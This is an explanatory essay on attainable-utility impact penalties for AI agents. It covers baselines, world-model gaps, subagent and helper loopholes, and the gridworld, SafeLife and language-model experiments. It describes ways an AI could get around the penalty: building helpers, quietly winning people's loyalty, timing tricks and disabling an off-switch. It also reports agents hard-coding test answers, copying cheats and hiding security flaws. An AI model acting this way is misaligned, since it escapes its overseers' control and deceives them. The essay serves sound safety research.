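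Handing control to a person might be a better default than idling. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related proposal by Kosoy, which measures an agent's performance against what it would achieve by always delegating to a human. As a baseline for AUP, this would make the comparison depend on the person who took over. If a driver had come to rely on the AI and now did whatever it suggested, the AI would have much the same influence over the car whether it kept control or handed it over, and that influence would cancel out of the comparison.

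## What the world model includes and where the AI ends

Under any baseline, the AI calculates its attainable utilities from its world model, which represents how people and things respond to its actions. The examples so far assumed that the AI knew the guard's habits exactly. A real AI would have to estimate them, and the penalty leaves out any influence that the model can't represent.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares a man playing a video game with a robot acting in the real world. The man is outside the game and can hold all of it in his head, but the robot is part of the world and smaller than it. The robot therefore can't store an accurate, detailed model of the world, and any model it does store must leave something out.

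### People, messages and time

If the model leaves out the guard, door D stays shut in every future the AI considers. The value for D is then 0 whether or not the AI corrects the guard's pay record, so the penalty is 0 instead of 0.45. Under the stepwise baseline, adding him to the model a month later doesn't restore the missing penalty, because by then he is already grateful whether the AI acts or does nothing. An inaction baseline could still count the effect of the correction, provided the AI can work out how he would have behaved if it had done nothing.

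A model can also include people without distinguishing between them. Suppose ten guards can each open D, each complies with probability 0.3, and the AI has time to ask only one. It corrects the pay record of one guard, whose compliance rises to 0.8. If the model contains only an average guard, compliance rises from 0.3 to 0.35 and the penalty is 0.045. If the model represents each guard separately, the AI would ask the one it helped, and the penalty is 0.45. An AI that models all ten but can't recognise the one it helped also gets a penalty of 0.045. In that case the lower figure is correct, because the AI can't direct its request to that guard.

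The Q-value is a maximum over the AI's actions, so it also depends on which actions are listed. In Armstrong's world with the glowing squares, the listed actions were moving, handling nearby objects and doing nothing, but Armstrong's argument also had the first robot make requests of the second and program it with rules that depend on past events. Turner accepted this as valid but pointed out that it enlarged the set of actions. Armstrong replied that requests and programming both counted as handling nearby objects, and later listed speech among the robot's abilities in the corridor world. With an obedient second robot next to the red button, the first robot's attainable utility is 0.9 if shouting is on the list and 0.43 if it isn't.

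No list of an AI's outputs is likely to be complete. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent inside its environment has no well-defined input and output channels. For example, a long pause before an AI answers may sway a worried customer, but few designers would list pausing as a message.

These omissions do less harm if the AI chooses its actions with the same model and the same list. An AI that doesn't represent shouting can't plan to command the second robot by shouting. The danger is greater when the penalty relies on a poorer model than the one that guides the AI's behaviour, or when the AI learns by trial and error. An AI that learns this way might find that friendly remarks on pay slips lead to more reward, without representing why. The guard's loyalty could then grow for years without being counted in the penalty.

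The penalty can be zero for slow influence even when the world model is perfect. Suppose the guard will learn of the corrected pay record only from his annual statement, 250 steps from now. The discount factor γ is 0.996, and his first answer about D is still final. An AI that wanted D open could ask at once, which is worth 0.299, or wait for his gratitude, which is worth 0.294. It would ask at once, so the gratitude adds nothing to the value for D and the penalty is zero. With γ = 0.9, the same happens for any delay of more than 10 steps. The gratitude adds no penalty when it arrives either, because by then it is present whether or not the AI acts.

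The AI may still have good reason to wait for it. In the earlier example of repeated favours, the guard's loyalty added an average of 0.15 primary reward per step, which would be worth nearly 14 in total if it started 250 steps from now. The AI discounts D and the favours at the same rate, but D opens only once, while the favours continue.

Finally, the auxiliary rewards may not depend on people. If every auxiliary goal concerns the positions of the robot's own joints, and nobody ever touches the robot, winning the guard's loyalty changes none of the auxiliary values. A designer can test for this by raising the guard's compliance in the model by hand. If no auxiliary value changes, the penalty can't count his loyalty.

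### Habits, learning and strategy

Even a model that includes everybody has to specify how they respond. The simplest option is a fixed rule, under which the guard opens D for three requests in ten however the AI has treated him. Correcting his pay record then does not change the value for D, and the penalty is zero. If the model represents him as a learner, his compliance depends on his experience of the AI, and the penalty can reach 0.45.

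The penalty depends on how persuadable the AI thinks he is. If the AI expects his gratitude to raise his compliance only from 0.3 to 0.4, the Q-value after correcting the record is 0.36 and the penalty is 0.09. With D as the only auxiliary goal and the default λ, correcting the record then reduces the AI's reward by 0.22 instead of 1.12, so a task worth 1 would justify it. Even if the AI soon discovers that his compliance is really 0.8, the stepwise comparison uses this discovery in both branches, so the additional 0.36 in Q-value never enters the penalty.

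An AI can also underestimate how persuasive it already is, and then it overstates the penalty. Suppose it could talk the guard into opening D three times in four without doing anything for him first. His gratitude would then add only 0.05 to that probability, and the correct penalty would be 0.045. An AI that put his chance of complying without a favor at 0.3 would overstate the penalty tenfold.

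Designers sometimes keep a model of people fixed on purpose. Systems that recommend content may nudge users towards extreme views, because extreme users are easier to predict. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to reward such a system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it gains nothing by changing them. They found that whether this works depends on where the model comes from. If designers fit it to data on how earlier users reacted, the system's behaviour still depends on how recommendations change opinions.

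A model that truly ignores such changes is useful for a primary reward, because it gives the AI less reason to influence people. In a penalty, the same model gives the AI more reason to influence them, because the AI can do so without changing its Q-values.

A strategic player also considers what the AI will do next. If opening D breaks a rule, for example, the guard will open it when he expects the AI to keep quiet and refuse when he expects it to report him. An AI that cares only about D neither gains nor loses by reporting him afterwards, so either expectation is consistent with the AI pursuing D as well as it can. The value for D is 0.9 if he expects silence and 0 if he expects a report. Both cases are Nash equilibria, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy, and the auxiliary goal does not determine which one the designer should assume.

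### Power in games with several players

In 2021 Jacob Stavrianos and Turner extended the definition of POWER to games with several players by making the other players' strategies part of it. Each player has a type, drawn at random, that determines their goal, and all of them choose their actions at once. For a given set of strategies σ, the power of player i is

POWER_i(σ) = E_θ[ max over a of E[ R_i(θ, a, b) ] ]

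Here θ is the player's type, a is the player's action, and b is the other players' actions, which follow σ. The player picks the best action for each goal while the others keep to their strategies.

Stavrianos illustrates this with a team project. Your power is greatest if your colleagues carry out all your wishes and least if they sabotage everything you attempt. It is usually somewhere in between, because your colleagues pursue their own goals, which partly agree with yours.

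Turner first tried to define power as the ability to get your way against everybody else's best efforts, but decided that this wasn't quite right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* uses a similar idea, describing players by the outcomes they can impose or rule out. On that view, the AI has no power to open D, because the guard can always refuse, however grateful he is. The 2021 definition does count his gratitude because it uses what he is likely to do. As a commenter observed, this creates the new and difficult problem of working out the other players' strategies.

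Assuming that everybody plays well does not reliably solve the problem. Suppose a guard hides a key in one of two drawers and the AI can search only one. The AI earns 1 if it finds the key, and otherwise the guard earns 1. If the guard chooses a drawer at random, the AI's power is 1/2. If he always uses the left drawer, the AI's power is 1. An AI that led him into that habit would double its power, but a model that assumed equilibrium play would put its power at 1/2 both before and after, so the penalty would be zero.

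The example also fits a theorem that Stavrianos proved for games in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total. The sum of their power is never less than that total, and it equals the total only in a Nash equilibrium. The sum can be higher because when a player makes mistakes, the others have the power to exploit them. If the guard always uses the left drawer and the AI searches at random, the AI's power is 1 and the guard's is 1/2, for a sum of 1.5. If both choose at random, the sum is 1.

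Power over a person can also differ from power to achieve a goal. *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Dennis, 2024) defines power for each pair of players, so a designer can see whether one player could ruin the others' rewards. An AI that controls the guard's pay has power over him in this sense even if he never opens a door for it. The attainable-utility penalty counts that power only if the AI could use it for an auxiliary goal.

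### What a fuller model of people needs

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, set out a more explicit model of how people decide, as part of a proposal for an AI that increases human power. They do not assume that people have correct beliefs about each other or that their strategies form an equilibrium. A person's behaviour is a mixture of two parts:

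behaviour = ν · habit + (1 − ν) · considered choice

The number ν is the probability that the person acts out of habit, which includes following social norms. A second number, β, sets how reliably the person picks the better option when they do think about it. The model also needs the person's beliefs about how other people will behave and a record of what the AI has committed itself to do. The habits, ν and β can all vary by situation.

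The earlier mistake about the guard could arise from a wrong value of ν. Suppose he opens D for three requests in ten when he acts out of habit, but always opens it when he is grateful and stops to think. If ν, the share of cases in which he acts out of habit, is 2/7, his compliance is 0.8. An AI that put ν at 6/7 would predict 0.4.

An AI can gain influence by changing what people believe about each other. For example, it might tell each guard that all the others already cooperate. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that an AI under their proposal might sometimes mislead people about each other this way. An attainable-utility penalty can count this influence only if the state includes the guards' beliefs, so that they can differ depending on whether the AI acts or idles.

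A designer could not simply copy the framework's treatment of commitments, because a penalty needs an estimate of what people really expect. The framework assumes that people expect the worst the AI could do without breaking a commitment. Heitzig and Potham chose this assumption to encourage the AI to make promises, not because it is realistic. For the guard who fears being reported, it gives a value of 0 for D until the AI promises to keep quiet, and 0.9 afterwards. If the AI could make the promise only on this step, the penalty for making it would be 0.9. Under AUP, the assumption would therefore discourage the promises it was meant to encourage.

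A later version, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), explains that people can't observe the AI's policy but adapt to what they have seen it do. This is the learner's model, with the AI's past behaviour recorded in the state. The paper leaves the question of how people affect one another's power to future research. That gap would matter for a penalty too. Suppose a colleague ignores the AI but opens door F for half of the guard's requests, one step after he asks. Correcting the guard's pay record raises the AI's value for F from 0.12 to 0.32, because the AI can ask the guard to ask the colleague. A model that treated the guard and the colleague separately would leave out this penalty of 0.20.

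Both papers warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate world models, particularly of human behaviour. Under an attainable-utility penalty, it would be very convenient for the AI to believe that nobody's opinion of it ever changes, because winning people's trust would then carry no penalty. Training the world model only to predict accurately, and not to increase the AI's reward, should reduce this danger, but it would not help much with people whose reactions the AI seldom observes.

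### Copies, tools and delegates

The formula also requires deciding where the AI ends, because the maximum covers only the AI's own actions. The decision makes no difference for tools. A key in a robot's gripper raises the robot's Q-values by the same amount whether we count the key as part of the robot or part of the world. The same is true of a fully obedient helper.

It is harder to say where the AI ends when it has a copy. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether a robot should act as though its decisions also control a second robot with the same program and experiences, and they answer that it depends on where one draws the boundary around "yourself". In Armstrong's grid, suppose the first robot is 8 moves from the red button and a copy working on the same task is one move away. The Q-value for the red button is calculated as if the first robot changed its goal. That value is 0.9 if the copy's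 goal changes too, but 0.43 if the copy carries on with the original task, which never takes it to the red button.

Coding agents already delegate in ways that blur the distinction. The software developer Simon Willison describes agents that start subagents, each with its own instructions and tools, for jobs such as reviewing code or running tests. These subagents often save time but, in his view, rarely achieve anything that was impossible without them. If the main agent can start the same subagents for any goal and at any time, they are much like tools, and both Q-values already include their abilities. But a test runner may report only the failures to the main agent. The main agent then knows less about what the subagent did, and its model may leave out some of the consequences.

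In a comment on *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Koen Holtman, a computing scientist and systems architect, objected to the way AUP draws this line. He traced the loophole to the term Q_R(s,∅) and considered deleting it. AUP would then penalize the AI's attainable utility itself instead of changes in it. If the guard were about to open D on his own initiative with probability 0.8, the AI could lower its penalty by locking him out. Holtman thought an incentive to hold people back would be bad, and suggested that the loophole exists because the penalty doesn't distinguish between humans and subagents.

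Turner replied that if the AI could observe the whole state of the world, the change would stop people from pursuing the auxiliary goals but not from becoming good at them. If it could observe only part, Turner thought the idea was "pretty decent". Turner didn't explain why in the reply, but if the auxiliary rewards depend on what the AI observes, people can act out of its sight without raising the penalty.

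Holtman also wrote the comment about Carl and the broken vase, to which Turner replied that responsibility is a red herring. Holtman argued that a robust penalty would have to use details of the particular environment, while Turner cited evidence that simple measures scale to complex environments. The formula doesn't have to settle who is to blame, but the world model still needs many of the details Holtman had in mind. Somebody has to decide whether it includes Carl, how he responds to the AI and whether he learns from what happens.

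Holtman's distinction would require a way to tell which parts of the world belong to the AI. The method in *Discovering Agents* looks for decisions that adapt when their effects change, and groups those that serve the same goal into one agent. It would probably group a loyal subagent with the AI that built it, as a designer of impact penalties might want. But when Kenton and colleagues applied the method to a human and a robot that share a goal, it also assigned all their decisions to a single agent, which they regard as an error to be fixed. The method could likewise count a guard who wants door E open for his own reasons as part of the AI.

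The result also depends on the level of detail in the description. Kenton and colleagues analyse a learning system with two components, one that predicts the reward of each action and one that follows the predictions. In a detailed description these are two agents with different goals, and in a coarser one they are a single agent. They consider both accurate. They also show that leaving a decision out of the model can make the method label its effects as decisions. If the guard's choice is missing, the method may label the movement of the door he controls as a decision.

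*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) replaces the yes-or-no test with a continuous measure and needs only an ordinary causal model. A designer could use it to give a thermostat less weight than a guard. But the measure captures only how strongly a system's behaviour is directed at a goal, so an AI's loyal delegate and a stranger pursuing his own plans could get the same score.

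## What the experiments have tested

Researchers have tested AUP mainly in two sets of simulated worlds, neither of which contains anyone the agent could persuade, recruit or empower. The results are good evidence that the penalty can protect objects and, with longer comparisons, stop an agent from disabling its off-switch. They provide very little evidence about how the penalty treats power an agent exercises through others.

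### Five gridworlds

The 2019 experiments by Turner and colleagues used gridworlds, small boards on which an agent can move in four directions or do nothing. The agent earned a primary reward of 1 for reaching a goal square in four of the five levels, and for rescuing a vase in the other, Offset. Each level also had a possible side effect that didn't change the reward. If the agent caused it, the researchers subtracted 2 from its score, but the agent never saw this deduction.

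Each of the 30 auxiliary rewards assigned every state a random number between 0 and 1. The agent learned its Q-values for them over 6,000 practice episodes.

The full AUP agent had a perfect model of the level and planned nine steps ahead. Turner and colleagues compared it with three variants that each changed one design choice. One used a starting-state baseline, another used an inaction baseline, and the third penalized only decreases. They also tested relative reachability, a standard learner with no penalty, and "model-free" AUP, which learned by trial and error and compared single steps.

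| Level | Side effect to avoid | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Standard |
| Damage | Bumping into a person who paces from side to side | Standard |
| Correction | Disabling the off-switch | Standard, relative reachability, model-free AUP, starting-state AUP, decrease-only AUP |
| Offset | Putting the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt | Relative reachability, inaction AUP |
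| Interference | Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | Starting-state AUP |

Only the full AUP agent passed every level. Turner and colleagues expected that relative reachability would pass too if it used the stepwise baseline and counted changes in both directions, so the results are mostly evidence for those two choices. Only five random auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent the side effect in the Options level. If an agent's abilities to pursue different goals were unrelated, it would probably need an enormous number of rewards before one happened to discourage the side effect.

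Two of the levels contain a person, but neither person responds to requests. The person in Damage paces back and forth and disappears if the agent bumps into them. The person in Interference serves only as the pallet's destination. No action makes either of them more willing to act for the agent, so the probability π(h|s,a), through which the guard's loyalty entered the Q-value, does not affect the results.

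The person in Damage affects the penalty only in the same way the crate does, because an agent that removes the person can never return to the states that included them.

Correction comes closest to testing power over people, because an agent that disables its off-switch escapes their control. But no operator decides anything in this level, and the agent has no way to send a reassuring report or win anyone's trust. (Correction is also where Turner tried out a later penalty based on the agent's own goal.)

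### SafeLife

A year later, Turner and colleagues moved to SafeLife, a much larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, where cells on a grid come alive or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The SafeLife agent walks around the grid creating and destroying cells. In the three "append" tasks, it earns reward for keeping grey cells alive in marked areas. In the "prune" task, it earns reward for removing red cells.

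The primary reward ignores green cells, which are used to test for side effects. The side-effect score measures how much the green cells at the end of an episode differ from how they would have been without the agent. Disturbing one green pattern typically adds about 4 to it.

SafeLife has billions of states, too many for the agent to learn Q-values for rewards that assign each state a random number. The researchers instead had the agent take random actions for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress each view of the grid into a single number, which they used as the only auxiliary reward. A second network learned Q-values for this reward over a million steps. The researchers then froze that network and trained the agent on its task, with the penalty, for another 3.9 million steps.

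The main comparison was with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, trained on the task reward alone. The AUP agent used the same algorithm with the penalty added. Another agent, called Naive, received a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value.

| Task | AUP's task reward | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | Naive compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append, easy | Higher than PPO's | 28% | Less reward, similarly few side effects |
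| Prune, easy | About the same as PPO's | About 75% | Less reward, far fewer side effects |
| Append, more green cells | Lower than PPO's | 63% | Less reward, fewer side effects |
| Append, with cells appearing at random | 111% of PPO's | 39% | Usually no reward at all |

In the first three tasks, little changes unless the agent changes it, so Naive's penalty was very close to the side-effect score, which gave it an advantage. In the last task, yellow cells kept appearing at random, and Naive moved erratically.

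AUP's results varied with the setup. In a separate set of runs on the easy append task, it had just over half of PPO's side effects, rather than 28%. AUP also did worse with more auxiliary rewards, which surprised the researchers because it had done better with more of them in the gridworlds. When they raised the weight of the penalty far enough, the agent stopped moving.

SafeLife contains no people. The cells follow fixed rules, and the sources of yellow cells behave the same way whatever the agent wants. An agent could perhaps arrange cells into a machine that kept working by itself, since the Game of Life can carry out any computation on an infinite grid. Such a machine would be an independent helper, but the paper doesn't report one. It warns that an agent may have distant effects that its auxiliary values don't reflect, and a helper's work would often be such an effect.

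The training method would also cause a problem if the environment included people. The network that estimates the auxiliary Q-values stops learning before the agent starts on its task. If the agent then won a guard's loyalty for the first time, the network would not have been trained on any examples of a loyal guard, and the penalty would count his loyalty only if the network happened to generalise correctly.

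### Armstrong's worlds remain on paper

Armstrong's worlds with a second robot would test what these experiments leave out. In 2020 Krakovna wrote that she believed Armstrong was working on implementing them, and Turner thought this would make a good project for somebody new to the field. Armstrong's series on subagents ended with two essays on time inconsistency, and nobody seems to have implemented the worlds since. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, still relies on Armstrong's argument to conclude that an agent can use a subagent to get around a penalty on gaining ability.

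An implementation with planning agents would probably just confirm the arithmetic, because an agent that knows the corridor world and maximises the formula will build the second robot. It is much less clear whether an agent that learns by trial and error would discover this strategy. It would have to assemble the robot, give it a suitable program and release it, and it would receive no reward until the robot reached the blue button. A failure to find the strategy in a small experiment would therefore be weak evidence about a more capable AI that could work it out in advance.

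Some later experiments include other agents. For example, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* combines a similar penalty with concern for others, which is different from testing whether the penalty counts the help other agents give the AI.

### Language-model agents

The nearest thing to a test on language-model agents comes from Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They keep the shape of the AUP penalty but replace the Q-values with scores from a group of overseers:

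Δ(s,a) = Σ over i of |q_i(s,a) − q_i(s,a₀)|

Here q_i is the score from overseer i, and a₀ is a cautious default action. The weight λ now rises after a harmful choice and falls after a safe one, so that the rate of harmful choices settles near the designer's target.

In the main experiment, a coding agent wrote three solutions to each of 300 real software problems. About half the time, the most thorough solution contained a security flaw that the researchers had told the agent to hide. Ten calls to a weaker model served as overseers, scoring each solution for anything suspicious. With a target of 10%, the system chose a flawed solution for 9.7% of the problems, compared with 55% when it ignored the overseers. The share of problems solved also fell, from 29% to 15.3%. Always choosing the least thorough solution would have solved 12%.

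This is good evidence that weak overseers can restrain a stronger agent, but the scores measure how suspicious a piece of code looks, not what the agent could achieve afterwards. An agent that slowly gained the trust of the whole software team would incur no extra penalty as long as its code looked clean.

Overman and Bayati also tested the method on text adventure games, in which a player can deceive, manipulate or betray other characters. In one game, with a target of 10%, the rate of ethical violations fell from 21.5% to 10.9%. The agent could influence these characters, but the overseers judged whether each action was harmful, dishonest or unfair, or failed to respect people's autonomy or trust. The method accepts any numerical score, so a designer could instead ask an overseer how much the agent could get the characters to do after each action. That would be closer to AUP, though it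 would depend on the overseer's guess.

The paper uses real Q-values in one small gridworld, where an agent crosses a field while trying not to harm eight species. The species multiply and die with the seasons, and none of them can do anything for the agent. Nobody seems to have published a test in which a language-model agent is penalized for changes in its own attainable utility.

### Reward and what a trained AI wants

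The arguments about loopholes assume an agent that maximises R_AUP. The planning agents in the gridworlds did this by computing the formula and searching for the best plan. In SafeLife, training made behaviour more likely if it had earned more R_AUP, but the resulting network need not represent R_AUP or aim to maximise it.

Turner came to see this distinction as very important, and argued in 2022 that reward shapes how a trained system makes decisions but need not become its goal. Turner has since added a note to an older essay on AUP, warning that the essay mistakenly treats rewards as goals.

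A later essay by Turner, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, defends the argument against apparent counterexamples. Coding models sometimes write the expected test answers into their programs instead of solving the problem. Turner regards this as finding an unintended solution to the task rather than pursuing reward for its own sake. As evidence, the essay cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead a model step by step towards rewriting its own reward function. The model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

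Turner has become somewhat less confident, because a language model already knows what reward is before reinforcement learning begins. Some commenters were even less confident. One thought recent models do want to solve "the task", meaning something closer to the reward than to what people intended, and another found it quite plausible that models would care about the reward itself.

If Turner is right, the formula is a weaker guide to how trained models behave. A trained AI may not look for a helper even if having one would reduce the penalty to zero, particularly if it never came across anything similar in training. It may also win the guard's loyalty despite the penalty of 0.45 for doing so. For example, it might learn a narrower habit, such as leaving pay records alone, and then win over the next guard in some other way.

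The SafeLife results already hinted at this gap. Subtracting a penalty can't increase the primary reward that an optimal agent earns, yet the AUP agents earned more primary reward than the PPO agents on two of the four tasks. Turner and colleagues suspected that the penalty had helped the agents learn, as extra rewards for intermediate progress sometimes do.

### Cheating that spreads without orders

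Trained models can also influence each other without anyone giving orders. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, most of them copies of a single model. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions forbade them to cheat and told them to report any task they couldn't complete.

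When the agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams whose members could see each other's earlier work, 94% of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat pass went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

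Those comparisons could partly reflect differences between the groups, but Vaid also controlled what agents saw. Adding one successful cheat to the record raised cheating from 9% to 86% in one model. It had no effect in another, Claude Opus 5.5, and all 84 agents reported the faulty test.

The cheater's influence did not depend on persuasion. When it also sent its teammates a message endorsing the cheat, 53 of 84 copied it, compared with 54 of 84 when it sent nothing. The influence did not always carry over to new problems. Agents who had seen a successful cheat were more likely to cheat again on a new problem in the same conversation (70% versus 32%), but none of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem.

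Vaid measured how often agents cheated, but did not calculate attainable utilities or test a penalty based on them. AUP would probably miss most of this influence, though. If the auxiliary goals were unrelated to the teammates' code, the cheat would not change how well the agent could achieve them, because the teammates copy the cheater without becoming more willing to do what it asks. Even with an auxiliary goal about their code, the stepwise penalty would be small, because an agent that idled for one round could usually post the same cheat in the next. Once the cheat was in the shared record, other agents could keep copying it while the original cheater did nothing.

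## Measuring ability with the AI's own goal

A helper can do the AI's whole task without changing the AI's ability to achieve any auxiliary goal. In 2020 Turner proposed closing this gap by measuring the AI's ability with the primary reward, the reward for its task, instead of random auxiliary rewards. An AI recruits a helper because it expects the helper to improve its performance on the task. That improvement should raise its attainable utility for the primary reward, regardless of who does the work.

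The proposal rests on Turner's "catastrophic convergence conjecture", which says that an AI with badly chosen goals would cause a catastrophe mainly by seeking power, and rarely because it wanted the catastrophe for its own sake. It would seek power because power helps with almost any goal, and people would lose out as it gained more. Turner put the chance that the conjecture is true at 70%. If it is true, penalizing the AI for becoming better able to achieve its own goal should remove its reason for gaining power.

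The change also seems to defeat the trick that worked on auxiliary goals, because a helper that keeps the measured value constant now also limits the AI's prospects of achieving its own task. Turner asked why an AI would bother to build such a helper.

Turner also considered an objection. The AI doesn't maximise its primary reward R. It maximises what is left of R after penalties, so perhaps its ability to earn that could soar while its ability to earn R stayed the same. The answer was a bound:

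V_R(s) ≥ V_AUP(s)

V_AUP(s) is the most the AI could earn from state s after penalties. Penalties only subtract, so no policy earns more with them than without them, and a limit on V_R also limits V_AUP. V_AUP can still rise as high as V_R. Turner noted this but did not think it important.

### How Turner built the equation

With the primary reward in both places, the penalty becomes

λ · |Q_R(s,a) − Q_R(s,∅)| / Q_R(s,∅)

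Measuring an AI's ability by the Q-values for its own goal penalizes it for doing its job, because a Q-value includes the reward for the action itself. Suppose an AI earns 1 for delivering a parcel and is in exactly the same position afterwards as if it had idled. Its Q-value is still 1 higher for delivering than for idling, so it incurs a penalty. Turner therefore dropped the immediate reward and compared only the attainable utilities of the states that follow. The researcher Evan Hubinger pointed out that this is safe only if it is safe for the AI to grab as much reward as it can in a single step.

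The next change replaces the divisor, Q_R(s,∅), because dividing by it still shrinks the penalty as the AI becomes more powerful. Turner thought that an AI might get from 0.5 to 0.9 of the highest possible value by being more useful to its designers, but that getting from 0.9 to 0.99 would probably mean taking power away from people. Suppose γ is close to 1, and an AI can achieve 0.99 if it acts now and 0.98 if it idles for a step. Dividing the difference of 0.01 by Q_R(s,∅) still gives only about 0.01. Turner instead divides by V_R(s) − Q_R(s,∅), the value the AI loses by idling once. That is also 0.01, so the scaled penalty is 1.

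Finally, Turner stopped counting decreases. A cautious AI often falls short of the best possible plan for its task, and Turner didn't want to penalize it for that, or for using up a reward that it can collect only once. The result is

R_AUP(s,a) = R(s,a) − λ · max(E_a[V_R] − E_∅[V_R], 0) / (V_R(s) − Q_R(s,∅))

where E_a[V_R] is the expected attainable utility of the next state if the AI takes action a, and E_∅[V_R] is the same after idling. If idling is already the best action, the denominator is zero and the AI simply idles.

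Designers would start with a large λ and lower it slowly until the AI did something useful. If every catastrophic plan incurred, say, ten times the penalty of the most ambitious plan the designers wanted, they would reach that plan before any catastrophic one and could stop there.

### The off-switch test

Turner tried the equation on Correction, the gridworld level with the off-switch. The earlier version of AUP that compares single steps disabled the switch whenever λ was 1 or less. The new version did so only when λ was 0.125 or less. At the 2019 default of 0.67, only the earlier version would disable the switch.

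The old agent incurred almost its whole penalty for finishing the level. The new agent incurs nothing for finishing, but it does incur a penalty for the moves that bring it closer. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher and a co-author of Turner's work on power, worked out how large that penalty is. Suppose the reward depends only on the state. If s′ is the state after the best action and s″ the state after idling, then

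V_R(s) − Q_R(s,∅) = γ · (V_R(s′) − V_R(s″))

The left-hand side is the denominator of the new penalty, and the bracket on the right is its numerator. The penalty for the best action is therefore λ/γ, however much or little the action achieves.

This probably explains the threshold in Correction. At a λ of 0.125, about eight such moves would cancel a reward of 1. If the route had been two moves long, the same agent would presumably have disabled the switch at any λ up to about 0.5. The new penalty is certainly heavier in this level, but the result may depend more on the length of the route than on the importance of the switch. Correction also can't be used to tell whether the penalty still allows useful work, because the agent can't reach its goal without disabling the switch.

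### Whether it counts an independent helper

The example of the guard with the master key shows how the repair works. The AI's task is to get door E open, for a reward of 1, and it can release the key only on this step. If it releases the key, the guard will certainly open E on the next step, whatever the AI does then. Otherwise, E stays shut. With door D as the auxiliary goal, the AI incurred no penalty as long as the guard treated requests about D as before.

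Under the new equation, the attainable utility of the next state is 1 if the AI releases the key and 0 if it idles. At γ = 0.9, V_R(s) is 0.9 and Q_R(s,∅) is 0. The scaled penalty is 1/0.9, or 1.11, and multiplying it by a λ of 0.67 gives 0.74. This is less than the 0.9 that the open door is worth to the AI, so it would still release the key, but any λ above 0.81 would stop it. The designer didn't have to know in advance that E mattered, because that follows from the task itself.

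This works because the AI had no other way to get E open. The corridor world from *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* is different, because there the first robot can reach the blue button itself. Reaching that button is the only measured goal, so the red button no longer matters. Suppose either robot would need 9 turns to get there by the short corridor, and assembling the second robot takes 3 turns.

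If the first robot walks, each of its 9 moves is the best available and incurs a penalty of λ/γ. If it assembles the second robot instead, its attainable utility stays at γ^9, or 0.39, because the first robot could still walk there in 9 turns before the second is ready, and the second will get there in 9 turns afterwards. Assembling therefore incurs no penalty, and neither does idling once the second robot is ready. The table gives the discounted totals at γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.67, including a case in which the second robot is faster.

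| What the first robot does | Primary reward | Total penalty | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to the blue button | 0.39 | 4.56 | −4.17 |
| Builds a second robot that needs 9 turns | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Builds a second robot that needs only 5 turns | 0.43 | 2.02 | −1.59 |
| Builds the fast robot but fixes its program so that it takes 9 turns | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 |

The penalty counts the fast robot because it makes the task more achievable. It doesn't count a helper that only replaces the AI's own efforts, even though those efforts would have been penalized heavily. In the last row, the first robot fixes the slow program at the start of assembly. That lowers its attainable utility, but the new equation doesn't penalize decreases. The penalty doesn't count the second robot's capability, however great, as long as that robot delivers no sooner than the first could have.

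Turner had noticed this gap in the bound. Without a second robot, the best the first robot can do after penalties is to idle and earn nothing. With a second robot ready to set off, the first can earn 0.39 while idling. V_AUP has risen to equal V_R, which is unchanged.

### Armstrong's objection about timing

Armstrong reached a similar conclusion with a different argument, in private correspondence with Turner. Once a helper exists, the AI can idle forever without a penalty, so the penalty could restrain it only while it builds the helper. Suppose construction takes N turns and is close to the best thing the AI could do for its task. The AI first writes the helper's program. If the AI finishes the helper on time, the helper holds the AI back for one turn and then starts on the task, but if the AI finishes one turn late, the helper starts immediately.

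At every point during construction, continuing and pausing for a turn then lead to the same result on the same date. The AI can attain the same primary reward either way, so the numerator of the penalty is zero. Ofer's monitoring device used the same kind of delay against auxiliary goals. The delay also works against the AI's own goal because it exploits the penalty's comparison with idling.

Turner's choice of denominator can stop the trick from working. If building the helper is the AI's best plan and the AI loses nothing by pausing, then idling is also a best action, the denominator is zero, and the AI idles under the equation. This uses up the spare turn, so any further pause would cause a delay, and each step of construction incurs a penalty of λ/γ. The trick still works against a penalty with a fixed scale. It also works if the AI has a slightly better way to do the task available,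 because the denominator is then positive while the numerator stays at zero.

Turner largely agreed with Armstrong about self-imposed restrictions but did not think the problem was fatal. Earlier objections to AUP had turned out to stem from particular design choices, and Turner expected this one to stem from how the equation measures inaction. That the problem remained after every other improvement was weak evidence that it was harder. Turner also accepted that an AI might build a helper to smooth out small changes in its attainable reward, but doubted that a hugely powerful helper would be the most efficient way to do so. Turner thought the incentive to set things up and then do nothing forever was probably one of the main remaining problems.

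### Side effects and the wrong goal

Krakovna objected to using the primary reward as the goal, because designers add an impact penalty when they don't trust that reward to express what people want. Random auxiliary goals have a decent chance of covering the outcomes people care about, whereas the primary reward leaves out the things the designer forgot.

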